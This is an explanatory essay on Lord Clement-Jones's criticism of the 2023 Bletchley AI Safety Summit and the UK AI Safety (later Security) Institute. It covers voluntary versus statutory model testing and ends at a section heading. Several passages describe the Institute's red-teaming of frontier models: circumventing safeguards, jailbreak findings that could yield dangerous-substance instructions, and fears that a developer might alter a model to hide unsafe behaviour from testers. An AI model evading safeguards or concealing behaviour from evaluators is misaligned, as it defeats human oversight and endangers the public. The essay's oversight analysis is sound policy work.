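# Lord Clement-Jones on the Bletchley AI Safety Summit and the UK AI Safety Institute

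## Who Lord Clement-Jones is, and what was agreed at Bletchley Park

Timothy Clement-Jones, who sits in the House of Lords as Lord Clement-Jones, is a British lawyer and Liberal Democrat politician who has worked on artificial intelligence policy since 2017. He has made most of his statements on the subject in the Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the UK Parliament, whose members revise bills and question ministers. In November 2023, Rishi Sunak's Conservative government brought other governments and the leading AI companies to Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking site, for the first international AI Safety Summit. On the summit's second day, the government launched a new public body, the AI Safety Institute. A committee chaired by Clement-Jones had proposed a global AI summit in London five years earlier, but by 2023 he had become a critic of Sunak's government.

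### Career and declared interests

His background is in company law. The UK Parliament's *Lord Clement-Jones* page lists posts as head of legal services at London Weekend Television, a broadcaster, and legal director of the retail group Kingfisher. From 1999 he held senior positions at DLA Piper, a global commercial law firm, including London managing partner from 2011 to 2016. He has been a consultant to the firm since 2018.

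He became a life peer in 1998 but took on his AI roles much later. According to the UK Parliament's *Parliamentary career* record, he became his party's digital spokesman in the Lords in June 2017 and its science, innovation and technology spokesman in February 2023. He chaired the Lords Artificial Intelligence Committee from June 2017 to March 2018, and in 2023 he sat on another committee that examined AI in weapon systems. He also co-founded and co-chairs the all-party parliamentary group on AI, an informal forum for members of both houses, according to The AI Summit London's *Lord Tim Clement-Jones CBE*.

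*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI regulation, treats the Lords committee's 2018 report as typical of the country's hesitance about new rules. The committee concentrated on biased algorithms, data protection and the market power of a few technology companies, and thought the risks that deserved attention were "far more mundane" than superintelligent machines. It judged existing regulation sufficient and recommended a voluntary code under which companies would tell people when AI was making significant decisions about them. It also wanted Britain to convene international discussion of AI ethics, starting with a summit in London by the end of 2019. The committee's view of regulation was therefore closer to the policy ministers adopted in 2023 than its former chairman's view was by then.

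The DLA Piper consultancy is his most relevant interest here because it concerns the subject he speaks on. The UK Parliament's *Interests declared by members of the Special Public Bill Committee* describes it as advice "on AI policy and regulation", and he opens speeches by declaring it, as in Parallel Parliament's *AI Superintelligence Debate* (2026). When he attacked the government's AI policy in July 2023, he only reminded the House of his entries in the register of interests. In 2025 he took a second relevant post as chair of the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society, which collects royalties for writers. He declared both posts in the debate transcribed in Parallel Parliament's *Technology Adoption Review*. Law firms earn money by guiding clients through regulation, so DLA Piper could gain from the rules he argues for, but it could also have clients who would rather not have them.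 The declarations alone don't show whether the consultancy influences his position, or in which direction.

### The 2023 white paper

In March 2023, Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, presented the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, a white paper that argued against introducing a bill yet. White papers are formal statements of government policy and often precede a bill. This one set out five principles: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and the ability to contest a decision and get redress. Ministers asked existing regulators to apply these within their own sectors, but the principles had no statutory force and regulators got no new powers. Ministers expected to introduce a legal duty on regulators to "have due regard" to the principles later, but kept the option of dropping it if the voluntary version worked.

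This approach regulates AI at the point of use, because the same technology can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. A customer service chatbot for an online clothes shop should not face the same rules as a similar program used in medical diagnosis, and the medicines regulator already knows far more about diagnosis than a new AI regulator would. Ministers thought that a new cross-sector regulator would confuse matters, and that early legislation would burden companies, especially small ones, before anyone knew which rules were needed.

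The approach is difficult to apply to general-purpose models. A company that trains a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, supplies it to thousands of other businesses rather than practising medicine or lending money itself, so a defect in the model can spread to all of them at once. Ministers acknowledged that such models were "unlikely to be directly 'caught' within the remit of any single regulator", but wrote that specific action would be "premature". They raised the possibility of requiring developers to report models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, without committing to it. They briefly mentioned existential risk as an example of a "high impact but low probability" danger for a central government team to monitor.

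In a Lords speech on 24 July 2023, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), Clement-Jones accepted much of the white paper's diagnosis of the risks. But he said its remedy amounted to "toothless exhortation by sectoral regulators to follow ethical principles", together with a failure to regulate AI development where no regulator existed. "Toothless" fairly describes the principles but slightly understates the force of existing law, because equality and data protection statutes still applied to AI. He acknowledged this, calling the coverage patchy. His complaint about development is stronger, because ministers had conceded the gap themselves.

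### From the white paper to the summit

By the time he spoke, Sunak's emphasis had changed. ChatGPT had appeared in November 2022, and around the time of the white paper an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it. All three met Sunak that month and, according to Ritchie and colleagues, told him that Britain could lead an international summit.

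Sunak announced the summit in June, saying he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home of global AI safety regulation". His government had set up a £100 million taskforce partly to build British capability in large models. It redirected the taskforce towards safety research and put Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur who had signed the pause letter, in charge. Officials and researchers began to speak of "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and of the dangers such models might pose in cyberattacks or biology. The prime minister seemed to Clement-Jones to "oscillate between various narratives", from a voluntary approach one month to existential risk the next.

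The two were somewhat at odds. In a speech at the Royal Society shortly before the summit, Sunak said that only the developers were testing frontier models and that even they did not fully understand them. He concluded that Britain should "not rush to regulate", since nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand. The summit was meant to start building that understanding.

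### The Declaration and the scientific report

About 150 representatives of governments, companies, universities and civil society met on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the first day the governments agreed the Bletchley Declaration. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries and the European Union, which is why some accounts give 28 signatories and others 29. New Zealand joined in October 2024. The list includes both the United States and China. China's presence had been in doubt because some Conservatives opposed inviting it, while Sunak's team thought an agreement without it would mean much less.

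The signatories agreed that frontier models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through deliberate misuse or loss of control, and that the models' abilities were hard to predict. This agreement was a real diplomatic result, but their promises to act on it were looser. They "resolve" to cooperate in identifying risks, to support an international network of safety research, and to build "respective risk-based policies" that may differ from country to country. They "affirm" that developers of frontier AI bear a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and "encourage" them to be open about their plans for measuring and limiting dangerous capabilities.

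No company signed the Declaration. It sets no deadline beyond a plan to meet again in 2024, and it includes no body to check compliance and no penalty. A government, including Britain's, could sign it without changing its laws. The signatories also recognised the importance of a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation, which is close to the title of Donelan's white paper.

The governments also agreed to support a "State of the Science" report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, to lead the writing, with an advisory panel drawn from the attending countries. The report was to summarise existing research and make no policy recommendations. This promise hardly needed enforcing, because Britain was paying for the work and could see it through. A draft came out six months later at the next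 summit, in South Korea.

### The agreement on testing

A smaller group met on the second day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement of what this session agreed, lists ten countries and the European Union, along with ten companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. China was not among the governments.

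This was the closest the summit came to placing a check on developers. Governments and companies "recognised the importance" of collaborating on testing the next generation of models. They acknowledged that someone should rigorously assess the risks of new models before and after release. Governments accepted an increasing role in seeing that outside evaluations take place, though chiefly for models developed within their own countries and under existing law there. Since most of the ten companies are American, that put most of the responsibility on the US government. Governments also "plan, depending on their circumstances", to invest in testing and to share results where they safely can.

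British ministers described the outcome in firmer terms. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) says the companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models. A week later, in the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), ministers told the Lords of a "joint agreement" to test frontier models before and after their release. The companies may well have said this during the session, but the session's statement contains no such specific undertaking from them. It also does not specify how early a company must hand over a model, how much access testers get, or what happens if they find something alarming.

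Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) correctly called the companies' agreement "non-binding". Sunak said of the companies that "we shouldn't rely on them to mark their own homework". Outsiders would now also check the companies' models if the companies gave them access, but the companies would still decide what to release.

The chair's summary records that "multiple participants" expected voluntary commitments to need a legal or regulatory footing eventually. Others suggested treating a model as dangerous until its developer had proved it safe, and making it pass through a series of "gates" before release. The participants left these ideas for later summits. So the case for binding rules, which Clement-Jones would press in the Lords, had supporters at Bletchley Park too.

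### The Institute's founding remit

Britain's contribution to the testing plan was the Institute, the former taskforce under a new name, still chaired by Hogarth. Parliament did not pass an Act to create it. Ministers promised to maintain the taskforce's 2024–25 funding level every year until the end of the decade, as long as it was needed.

*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government's launch document, gave the institute the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. The institute had three functions. The first was to evaluate advanced AI systems for abilities that could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a weapon, effects on society such as bias and manipulation, the strength of their safeguards, and any tendency to escape human control. The second was to do basic research on AI safety, including how to improve evaluations.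 The third was to pass information between governments, companies, academics and the public on a voluntary basis.

The argument for having a public body do this is good. Most evaluations of the leading models took place inside the companies that made them, and nobody outside could verify the results. Some tests also require secret knowledge that only a government holds, for instance about weapons.

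According to the document, the Institute "is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation". Its findings would inform the white paper's regulatory approach, which stayed in place. It would not certify any system as safe, partly because evaluations can miss things, and it would take no responsibility for release decisions. If its staff found a dangerous ability in a model, they could tell the developer and ministers, but neither the staff nor ministers gained any power to stop the release.

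They could not insist on seeing the model either. The leading companies had earlier pledged "priority access" to the taskforce, and ministers wrote that they would "seek" the same for the Institute. The UK government's press release for the launch, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, quotes executives of seven AI companies who look forward to partnership and collaboration, but none of them mentions handing over an unreleased model. Voluntary access has still sometimes worked. In June 2026, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister told the Lords that the Institute, by then renamed, had been given Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release.

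## The summit: what he asked of it and how he judged it

Clement-Jones never opposed the summit. From June 2023 he pressed ministers to accompany it with binding rules for AI companies, and his later criticism was mostly that they hadn't. Until 2024 Viscount Camrose, a hereditary peer and junior technology minister, answered him for the government. Camrose's brief covered AI and intellectual property, according to UKTN's *Conservative AI boss on safety summit aims and risk of snubbing China* (2023).

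### Questions in June and July 2023

On 26 June 2023, in the same month that Sunak announced the summit, the Lords discussed the prospects for a global agreement on advanced AI. Clement-Jones asked how Camrose could reconcile the white paper's "tentative and voluntary sectoral approach" with Sunak's talk of an existential threat and his wish to lead the world in AI safety. He also asked whether to expect a "screeching U-turn".

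Camrose rejected the word "tentative". In Parallel Parliament's transcript he gives three reasons for the white paper's design: it avoided duplicating the work of existing regulators, it did not single out technologies that were changing quickly, and it left ministers free to adapt. These are decent reasons for not creating a new regulator to oversee chatbots in shops and hospitals, but they don't address Clement-Jones's question, which was what a government should do if it thinks the models themselves could be catastrophic. Later in the exchange Camrose accepted much of that premise. He told another peer that the danger from machines more intelligent than people could become real if countries ignored it, and proposed international work towards "a single interoperable regulatory and safety regime".

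Clement-Jones returned to the subject on 24 July, in the speech where he accused Sunak of oscillating between narratives. As Parallel Parliament records, he asked when the summit would take place, what the government's AI taskforce was for, and whether countries could agree on common standards. He also asked whether Britain needed to regulate before the arrival of artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most intellectual work.

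He meant that last question seriously. According to the writer Calum Chace's summary of a podcast interview from early 2023, he thought a combination of AI systems might outperform the human mind in not much more than 10 to 15 years. So his later complaint about the summit's focus did not come from disbelief in advanced AI. Most of the July speech, though, was about more immediate problems, such as biased decisions, live facial recognition, deepfakes and sexual abuse imagery.

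Camrose said the summit would happen "this year" and that the taskforce's chair reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. He called the white paper a "first step" and said ministers were "unafraid to take further steps if needed". He acknowledged the warnings about artificial general intelligence, but Parallel Parliament's record of his reply contains no direct answer on whether regulation should come first. He promised that the summit would drive "targeted, rapid international action to guarantee safety and security" at the frontier. A guarantee was a harder test for the summit than the one Clement-Jones had set, and the Bletchley Declaration came nowhere near providing one.

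### A week before Bletchley

On 24 October, with the summit approaching, Clement-Jones cited Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who had said that sandwich shops faced more regulations than AI companies. Clement-Jones asked whether the government would put more "regulatory meat" in its "AI sandwich". He wanted "clear, effective and proportionate regulation" of the risks that the G7 countries had identified that year.

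Camrose replied that the British government spent more on AI safety than any other and had assembled the greatest concentration of expertise anywhere. Ministers had concluded from that expertise that it was too early to regulate, because nobody yet understood AI's risks or potential well enough. Premature rules could burden businesses for no benefit, or fail to protect people from dangers nobody had yet noticed.

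The worry about unnoticed dangers is the stronger part of this case, because a statute designed for the models of 2023 might have regulated the wrong features of later ones. The worry about burdens is weaker because, as Clement-Jones had pointed out in July, British developers with international ambitions would have to satisfy EU law and American risk standards anyway.

A few minutes later Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, a Labour peer, asked Camrose about reports that the government wanted companies to accept voluntary guidelines at the summit. According to Parallel Parliament, he answered that the White House had secured the voluntary agreement in question, and that it "needs to be codified to make it non-voluntary". He said the summit would discuss this, but it left the companies' promises voluntary. Camrose may have meant an international code rather than a British Act. Even so, if ministers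 knew enough to want the promises made binding, it is hard to see how they knew too little to start regulating.

Russell's line also needs some care, because general laws already applied to AI companies. But they had no equivalent of the hygiene inspector, an official with the right to examine what they make.

### Pedicabs and aeroplanes

The King's Speech, in which the monarch reads out the government's plans for legislation, took place five days after the summit. It included a bill to regulate London's pedicabs, the pedal-powered taxis that mostly carry tourists, but no AI bill. On 14 November Clement-Jones asked Camrose whether he was embarrassed that ministers seemed to give pedicabs a higher priority than AI.

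Camrose was "not embarrassed in the slightest". Earlier in the exchange, which Parallel Parliament gives in full, he had said that the government was not "anti legislation" but objected to legislating before it fully understood the technology. It would consider a law if there was evidence of substantial risks that other measures could not handle, and he expected the scientific report commissioned from Yoshua Bengio to help provide that evidence. He denied that AI was unregulated, citing the general laws that already applied to it. The leading companies had published their safety policies at the technology secretary's request, and he hoped this would start a "race to the top".

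He told Clement-Jones that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had compared regulating AI at that stage to regulating commercial air travel in 1925. People could grasp in theory what the technology might do, but they lacked the evidence to regulate it properly.

LeCun had actually told the Financial Times that regulating leading-edge models would be like regulating the *jet* airline industry in 1925, before anyone had invented jet aircraft. Leaving out "jet" undermines Camrose's argument, because airlines were already carrying passengers in 1925, and Parliament had passed an Act to control air navigation five years earlier to give effect to an international convention. Camrose's version of the comparison therefore supports Clement-Jones, since Britain had agreed rules for a young technology with other countries and put them into law without waiting for it to mature.

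The original comparison is stronger, since writing safety rules for a machine that doesn't exist is very hard. But it applies better to superhuman systems, which LeCun thought were remote, than to the models companies were already selling in 2023. He was also an awkward source for a government that had just hosted a summit on catastrophic risk. In the same interview he called the idea that AI might kill humanity "preposterous", and his employer, which championed openly available models, had a commercial interest in avoiding controls on them.

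LeCun did support some regulation. In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, from earlier in 2023, he objects to regulating research and development but is "all for regulating products that get in the hands of people". That view fits the British policy of regulating AI at the point of use, but it fits equally well with binding rules for AI products, which the white paper did not provide.

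The pedicab jibe shows that ministers had some parliamentary time available, but not that they would have known what to put in an AI bill. Pedicabs were a small, familiar problem that a short bill could fix, whereas ministers had been able to fund a taskforce and hold a summit on AI without legislation.

Camrose's promise to gather evidence and then regulate would have been more convincing if he had said how much evidence would be enough. By November 2025 the Institute had tested more than 30 frontier models, but a minister in the Labour government that had replaced Sunak's still could not give a date for a bill (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, 2025). Two months later, the government still held that existing regulators should deal with the "vast majority" of AI at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI Debate*, 2026).

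His warning about cost has found some support. A peer who advises AI companies told the House in that November 2025 exchange that the EU's AI Act had contributed to a 20% fall in the number of AI firms formed in the region, and that compliance cost up to €500,000 a year for high-risk systems. The peer did not name the analysis behind these figures, so they are worth treating cautiously.

On 4 December 2023, Clement-Jones asked why the government's new data protection bill was weakening the safeguards for people when AI systems make decisions about them, even though the government had just held "a whole summit about the risks of AI". He called this "perverse even by this Government's standards".

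Camrose answered, according to Parallel Parliament's transcript, that the bill would replace a general prohibition on automated decision-making with specific safeguards. Organisations would have to tell people about such decisions, and people could ask for a human review. He also said that senior officials' combined doctoral-level experience in AI safety had grown from three years to 150 since the taskforce began. That was progress in studying frontier models, but it had little to do with the bill. Ministers could not argue that the risk was too new to regulate, because Parliament already had a law on automated decisions and they were proposing to loosen it.

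### His verdict in March 2024

On 22 March 2024 the Lords debated a bill from Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative backbencher, that would have created an AI authority. Clement-Jones supported it and criticised the government over Bletchley. According to the text of his speech on Parallel Parliament, he said the summit had seemed to deal with existential risk, but that AI also carried other risks, including misinformation, child sexual abuse and the power of the big technology companies, which might capture their regulators. He also said that it was one thing to discuss existential risk and "quite another" then not to regulate.

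These complaints are compatible, although they can seem to conflict. Clement-Jones thought that ministers had given too little attention to familiar harms and had also failed to act on the danger they chose to emphasise.

The complaint about focus is only partly fair to the summit. Camrose had told UKTN beforehand that frontier risks were "just one piece" of the puzzle, and the first day's agenda included election disruption, the erosion of social trust and global inequality. In the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes* (2023), the philosopher John Tasioulas observed that the Declaration extended "safety" to include human rights and the UN's development goals. Still, the summit approached these subjects mainly through frontier AI, although far less advanced programs can also do harm, such as by unfairly rejecting loan applications.

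As the summit closed, Greg Clark, the Conservative chair of the Commons science committee, called for near-term problems to receive the same urgency as frontier risks (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Bletchley Park AI summit SITC Chair comment*, 2023). Clement-Jones's point was therefore not purely partisan.

In November, Camrose had only declined to rule out legislation. According to Hansard, Parliament's official record, he now said that every country would need it once understanding of the risks from the most capable systems had "matured". He warned that legislating too soon could produce measures that were ineffective, disproportionate or quickly out of date. He and Clement-Jones were now closer on whether Britain would eventually need a law, but they still disagreed about when. Camrose gave neither a date nor a way to tell when understanding had matured.

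Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, judged the summit much more favourably. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, he argues that the alternative to Bletchley was no meeting at all, rather than a better one. He points out that engineers built the internet without security in mind, and that governments were still dealing with the consequences. He thought Bletchley was more of a conference than a summit and was never going to produce a binding agreement. But it had brought China into the discussion and set up further meetings, whose deadlines would make governments and companies do some work.

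Martin nevertheless shared the concern about focus. He recalled that governments had once prepared for a "Cyber Pearl Harbor" and neglected the software flaws behind everyday theft and disruption. He feared that hype about extinction would similarly divert effort from present risks.

Brent Mittelstadt, director of research at the Oxford Internet Institute, judged the summit more harshly, telling the University of Oxford that its outcomes felt "more like a step in the wrong direction". He thought the summit was effectively ignoring a decade of research on how to deal with the harms of existing systems. He said governments should not use frontier AI as an excuse to avoid regulating harms that were already well established.

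Clement-Jones shared Mittelstadt's impatience for binding rules, but he did not suggest that the summit had made matters worse. Martin's defence largely fails to answer the complaint about regulation, because Sunak's government could have asked Parliament to change British law, even though a meeting of 28 countries could not change it.

### Bletchley as a benchmark

Britain, by then under a Labour government, declined to sign the declaration from the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025. On 29 April Clement-Jones asked Lord Vallance, the science minister, what this implied for any future AI bill. He said sixty other countries had signed. He noted that the government had hosted Bletchley and signed the Seoul communiqué in 2024, and asked whether it was now "going backwards".

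He had criticised the Bletchley summit a year earlier, but he now used it as the standard for judging Britain's willingness to join international commitments. The content of the Paris text probably suited him better than that of the Bletchley one, since the passage he quoted called for AI to be open, inclusive, transparent and ethical as well as safe.

The comparison was a little unfair to Vallance, because Labour was departing from the previous government's practice. Sunak's Conservatives had hosted Bletchley and co-hosted Seoul, as the Commons statement in StreetGuide's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) confirms. The Paris declaration was also non-binding, so signing it would not have addressed Clement-Jones's complaint after Bletchley about the lack of legislation.

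Vallance replied that the government was "most certainly not going backwards", but, in the exchange that Parallel Parliament records, he did not explain why it had refused to sign. He pointed to the Institute as evidence of British leadership, saying it was examining new models, working with similar bodies abroad and publishing its approach.

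## The Institute: what he supports and what he finds missing

Clement-Jones's support for the Institute mostly has to be inferred. In two January 2026 speeches, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026) and *Superintelligent AI* (2026), he mentioned it only to criticise it. In the first debate, Lord Leong, replying for the Labour government, credited the Conservatives with founding it. But Clement-Jones objected to the Institute's name and lack of power, not to its testing, which suggests he wants it to do more.

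The best evidence that he approves of this kind of work predates the Institute. In *Responsible AI, Public Policy, and Social Impact*, a CXOTalk interview published on 21 July 2023, he rejected the moratorium on AI development that many technologists wanted. He thought governments could fairly quickly agree on standards for testing AI systems, assessing their risks and monitoring them continuously. He said it would be a "great achievement" if these became part of the industry's culture on both sides of the Atlantic, "whether or not it's obligatory".

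Three days later he told the Lords that the white paper's voluntary principles were toothless. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a testing standard specifies what a developer should examine. Others can then check whether the developer did so, and he expected American courts to hold companies liable if they hadn't. The white paper's principles were much vaguer. He was also describing a minimum, and he wanted to start early because by the time artificial general intelligence arrived "it'll be too late".

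The Institute has since done part of what he hoped for. It tests models and publishes its methods, but it does not certify models. He had expected companies to need a certificate to sell AI systems to consumers. In January 2026 he told the Lords that "voluntary approaches are failing" and asked for "clear mandates, not advisory powers".

### The change of name

In the same speech, on 8 January 2026, he complained that the government had "inexplicably" replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the Institute's name, "muddling two distinct concepts". He didn't define them, but engineers usually use "safety" for preventing the harm a system might do, including by accident, and "security" for protection against deliberate attack. A model that escapes its developer's control would then be a safety problem, and a criminal who uses one to break into a bank would be a security problem. He also wanted safety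 defined more broadly, to cover financial, societal, reputational and mental health risks as well as physical harm.

"Inexplicably" was unfair, because Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, had explained the name change when he made it. In UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), his statement of 24 February, he wrote that the new name better reflected the staff's "essential remit". They worked on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Their work did not centre on freedom of speech or on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination", which other parts of his department handled. He also announced a new team that would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse of AI.

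The Institute's 2023 launch document included bias among the effects on society it would evaluate, so Kyle wasn't quite right to say that these were the priorities the staff had "always focussed on". The government therefore narrowed the remit, moving away from the broader idea of safety that Clement-Jones favours.

But the safety research continued under the new name. Kyle accepted in his statement that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. Leong told the Lords that the Institute's alignment project would distribute up to £15 million for research on keeping advanced systems controllable and obedient to human instructions. The Institute has also run large experiments on how conversational AI changes people's opinions, and published them in Science. The new name describes the work less well than the old one did, which supports Lord Clement-Jones's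 complaint about muddle, but there is little sign that the change stopped the Institute from studying loss of control.

### How the Institute gets access to a model

In May 2023 Sunak persuaded the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to let British officials examine their models before release. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) recounts that the two sides had negotiated the phrase "early or priority access" without agreeing on what it meant in practice.

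Officials first asked the companies for their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone would need to run a copy. The companies refused because the weights were their most valuable property, and if they gave them to one government, others would ask too. The officials then realised they could run their planned tests through a chat interface. They dropped the request and privately conceded that it had been a mistake.

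According to TIME, the companies let the Institute's staff connect to unreleased models, which stay on the companies' own computers. Some researchers feared that a company able to watch the tests could adjust its model to hide unsafe behaviour. The companies therefore agreed not to keep logs of the tests, and they don't require individual testers to identify themselves.

The staff keep classified information out of their questions. They ask about a harmless virus that requires the same laboratory skills as a dangerous one. If the model can give detailed expert advice on the harmless virus, they conclude that it could do so for the dangerous one. They also try to get round the model's safeguards and measure how well it carries out long tasks on its own.

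Afterwards the Institute gives its findings to the company, which decides what to change and when to release the model. The Institute often doesn't publish its results or disclose whether the company acted on them, citing security and intellectual property.

Ministers have since signed memoranda of understanding with several developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere. These put the cooperation in writing, but access still depends on the developers' consent. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that changing this would take legislation.

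### When a company refuses or goes ahead anyway

If a company refuses access, officials can ask again, and ministers can lobby on their behalf. If the company ignores a finding, the Institute can warn ministers, publish what it knows, or help likely victims prepare.

In June 2026 a peer told the Lords that the Institute had found ways around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos models before their launch. The peer said that some of these could have let users extract instructions for making dangerous substances, but that Anthropic had released the model "regardless". The minister does not dispute this in the transcript on Westminster Brief. She replied that the Institute had worked with the National Cyber Security Centre to advise companies and regulators on protecting themselves, and that basic precautions would make many of the new capabilities less effective.

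The exchange doesn't show that Anthropic ignored the Institute. The company may have fixed some of the weaknesses before launch and judged the rest tolerable, but British law left that judgment to Anthropic alone.

Another peer in the same exchange said the American government gave Anthropic less than 90 minutes to cut off access for everyone who was not a US citizen. The minister confirmed that both models were by then unavailable worldwide. Britain had examined the models in advance but could only issue guidance, while the United States could have them withdrawn.

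Clement-Jones had described this weakness on 29 January, when he said the Institute "has advisory powers only". He credited the point to Lord Tarassenko, an engineer who sits as an independent peer. Ministers do not really contest the description. On 26 January Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answering for the government, had called the Institute's research "advice the Government listen to and take very seriously", according to Parallel Parliament's transcript. If anything, "powers" is too strong a word, because the Institute is a directorate of the technology department.

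The Institute cannot insist on testing any product, and its tests cannot ensure safety. Yet a minister told the Lords on 22 January that it "does all the necessary tests to ensure safety before any products are rolled out", as Westminster Brief records. Geoffrey Irving, then the Institute's chief scientist, had told TIME a year earlier that the science of evaluation was not strong enough to rule out all risks. He thought some of the experiments that would give more confidence could only take place inside the companies.

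### The testing record

By January 2025 the Institute had tested 16 models, at least three of them before release: Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A year later Leong put the total at more than 30. That is a good record for a body that relies on invitations, although some of those models may have been tested only after release.

Leong also told the Lords that companies were using the findings to strengthen "real-world safeguards", including protections against cyber risks, but gave no examples. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the technology department's annual report, say the Institute's pre-deployment testing identified dozens of vulnerabilities. In joint tests with its American counterpart, the Institute found that people could "routinely" circumvent the safeguards on a version of Claude.

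Companies may not fix the weaknesses the Institute finds, though. In January 2025, TIME judged that the Institute had yet to prove its testing could make AI systems safer. Leong's statement suggests progress since then, but he did not say how many weaknesses companies had fixed or how many remained when they released their models. His claim is plausible because developers have their own reasons to fix flaws they are shown, but outsiders would need those numbers to check it.

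The Institute can also do useful work without any company's permission. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the AI Security Institute compared the hacking abilities of models that anyone can download with those of closed models, which companies keep on their own servers. Two recent downloadable models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

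This result is relevant to a worry Clement-Jones raised in the 2023 interview. Meta had just released its Llama model for anyone to download, which made him "quite nervous", and he wanted the company to publish a full impact assessment. If the gap stays this small, a dangerous ability that the Institute finds in a closed model could be freely available about half a year later, and nobody can withdraw a model once people have copied it. A power to delay closed models would therefore give people time to strengthen their defences, but perhaps not much.

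The Institute's advice can also carry weight because it reaches the top of government, even though no developer has to follow it. On 29 November 2026 the Institute wrote to Andy Burnham, the prime minister, who read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day. The Institute warned that companies are using AI to build their next models and that this seems to be speeding up development, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). It also told him that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham called for a G20 agreement in 2027.

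### The White House intervenes

In September 2026 the Institute nearly lost the access that most of this work depends on. Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the Institute until the US government had tested them. Officials wanted to make sure American systems were secure first, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). One official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies".

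Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the Institute. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the company had now declined to submit a model for the second time in a month.

The White House reversed its position in October. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reported that developers could again give Britain early access without coming into conflict with the administration. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reported that Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, had privately lobbied for this. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. It was probably longer for Anthropic, which had started withholding models earlier.

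The episode supports Clement-Jones's view that the Institute is in a weak position, but it exposes a problem he had not mentioned in January. He was concerned that the Institute could only advise. In September it could not even run the tests on which to base its advice, and the obstacle was a foreign government rather than a reluctant company.

A British legal duty to provide access might have helped, because it would have given the companies a reason to turn down a request from the White House. It would have helped much less against a formal order like the one in June. Britain has little jurisdiction over companies based in the United States, and a company facing conflicting demands from two governments could delay selling its new models in Britain.

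### The case for goodwill

Defenders of the voluntary arrangement can point out that it secured access before any law existed. The minister who answered questions in June 2026 said the Institute saw models early because developers respected it. The dispute over weights gives this view some support. Officials strained relations when they demanded everything, and got most of what they needed after they asked for less. In October, too, persuasion restored access faster than Parliament could have passed a bill.

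Compulsion might also give the Institute worse access. A law can require a company to provide a login, but it is harder to make its researchers explain how they trained the model or help design a revealing experiment. Their help matters because, as Irving said, some experiments may only be possible inside the companies. A developer that resented the tests could do only what the law required.

The drawback is that the Institute has to stay on good terms with the companies it examines. Irving told TIME that this was hard to avoid while the arrangement was "purely voluntary". His colleagues may be entirely rigorous in private, but they have a reason to be careful about criticising a developer in public when they need access to its next model. The government has a similar reason, because it wants these companies to invest in Britain.

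The argument for goodwill is also a better reason to use legal powers sparingly than to go without them. Banks cooperate every day with supervisors who could compel them but rarely need to. Goodwill has so far worked fairly well in getting the Institute access to models, but it gave Britain no say over whether Anthropic released Fable 5.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest the Institute depend less on early access. They want it to help build a British industry of independent AI testers and to do more research on subjects such as identifying AI agents and tracing their actions. These changes would make the Institute more useful during another dispute with Washington, but they would not answer Clement-Jones's objection, because developers could ignore that work too.

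## Voluntary commitments or law: his argument and the replies

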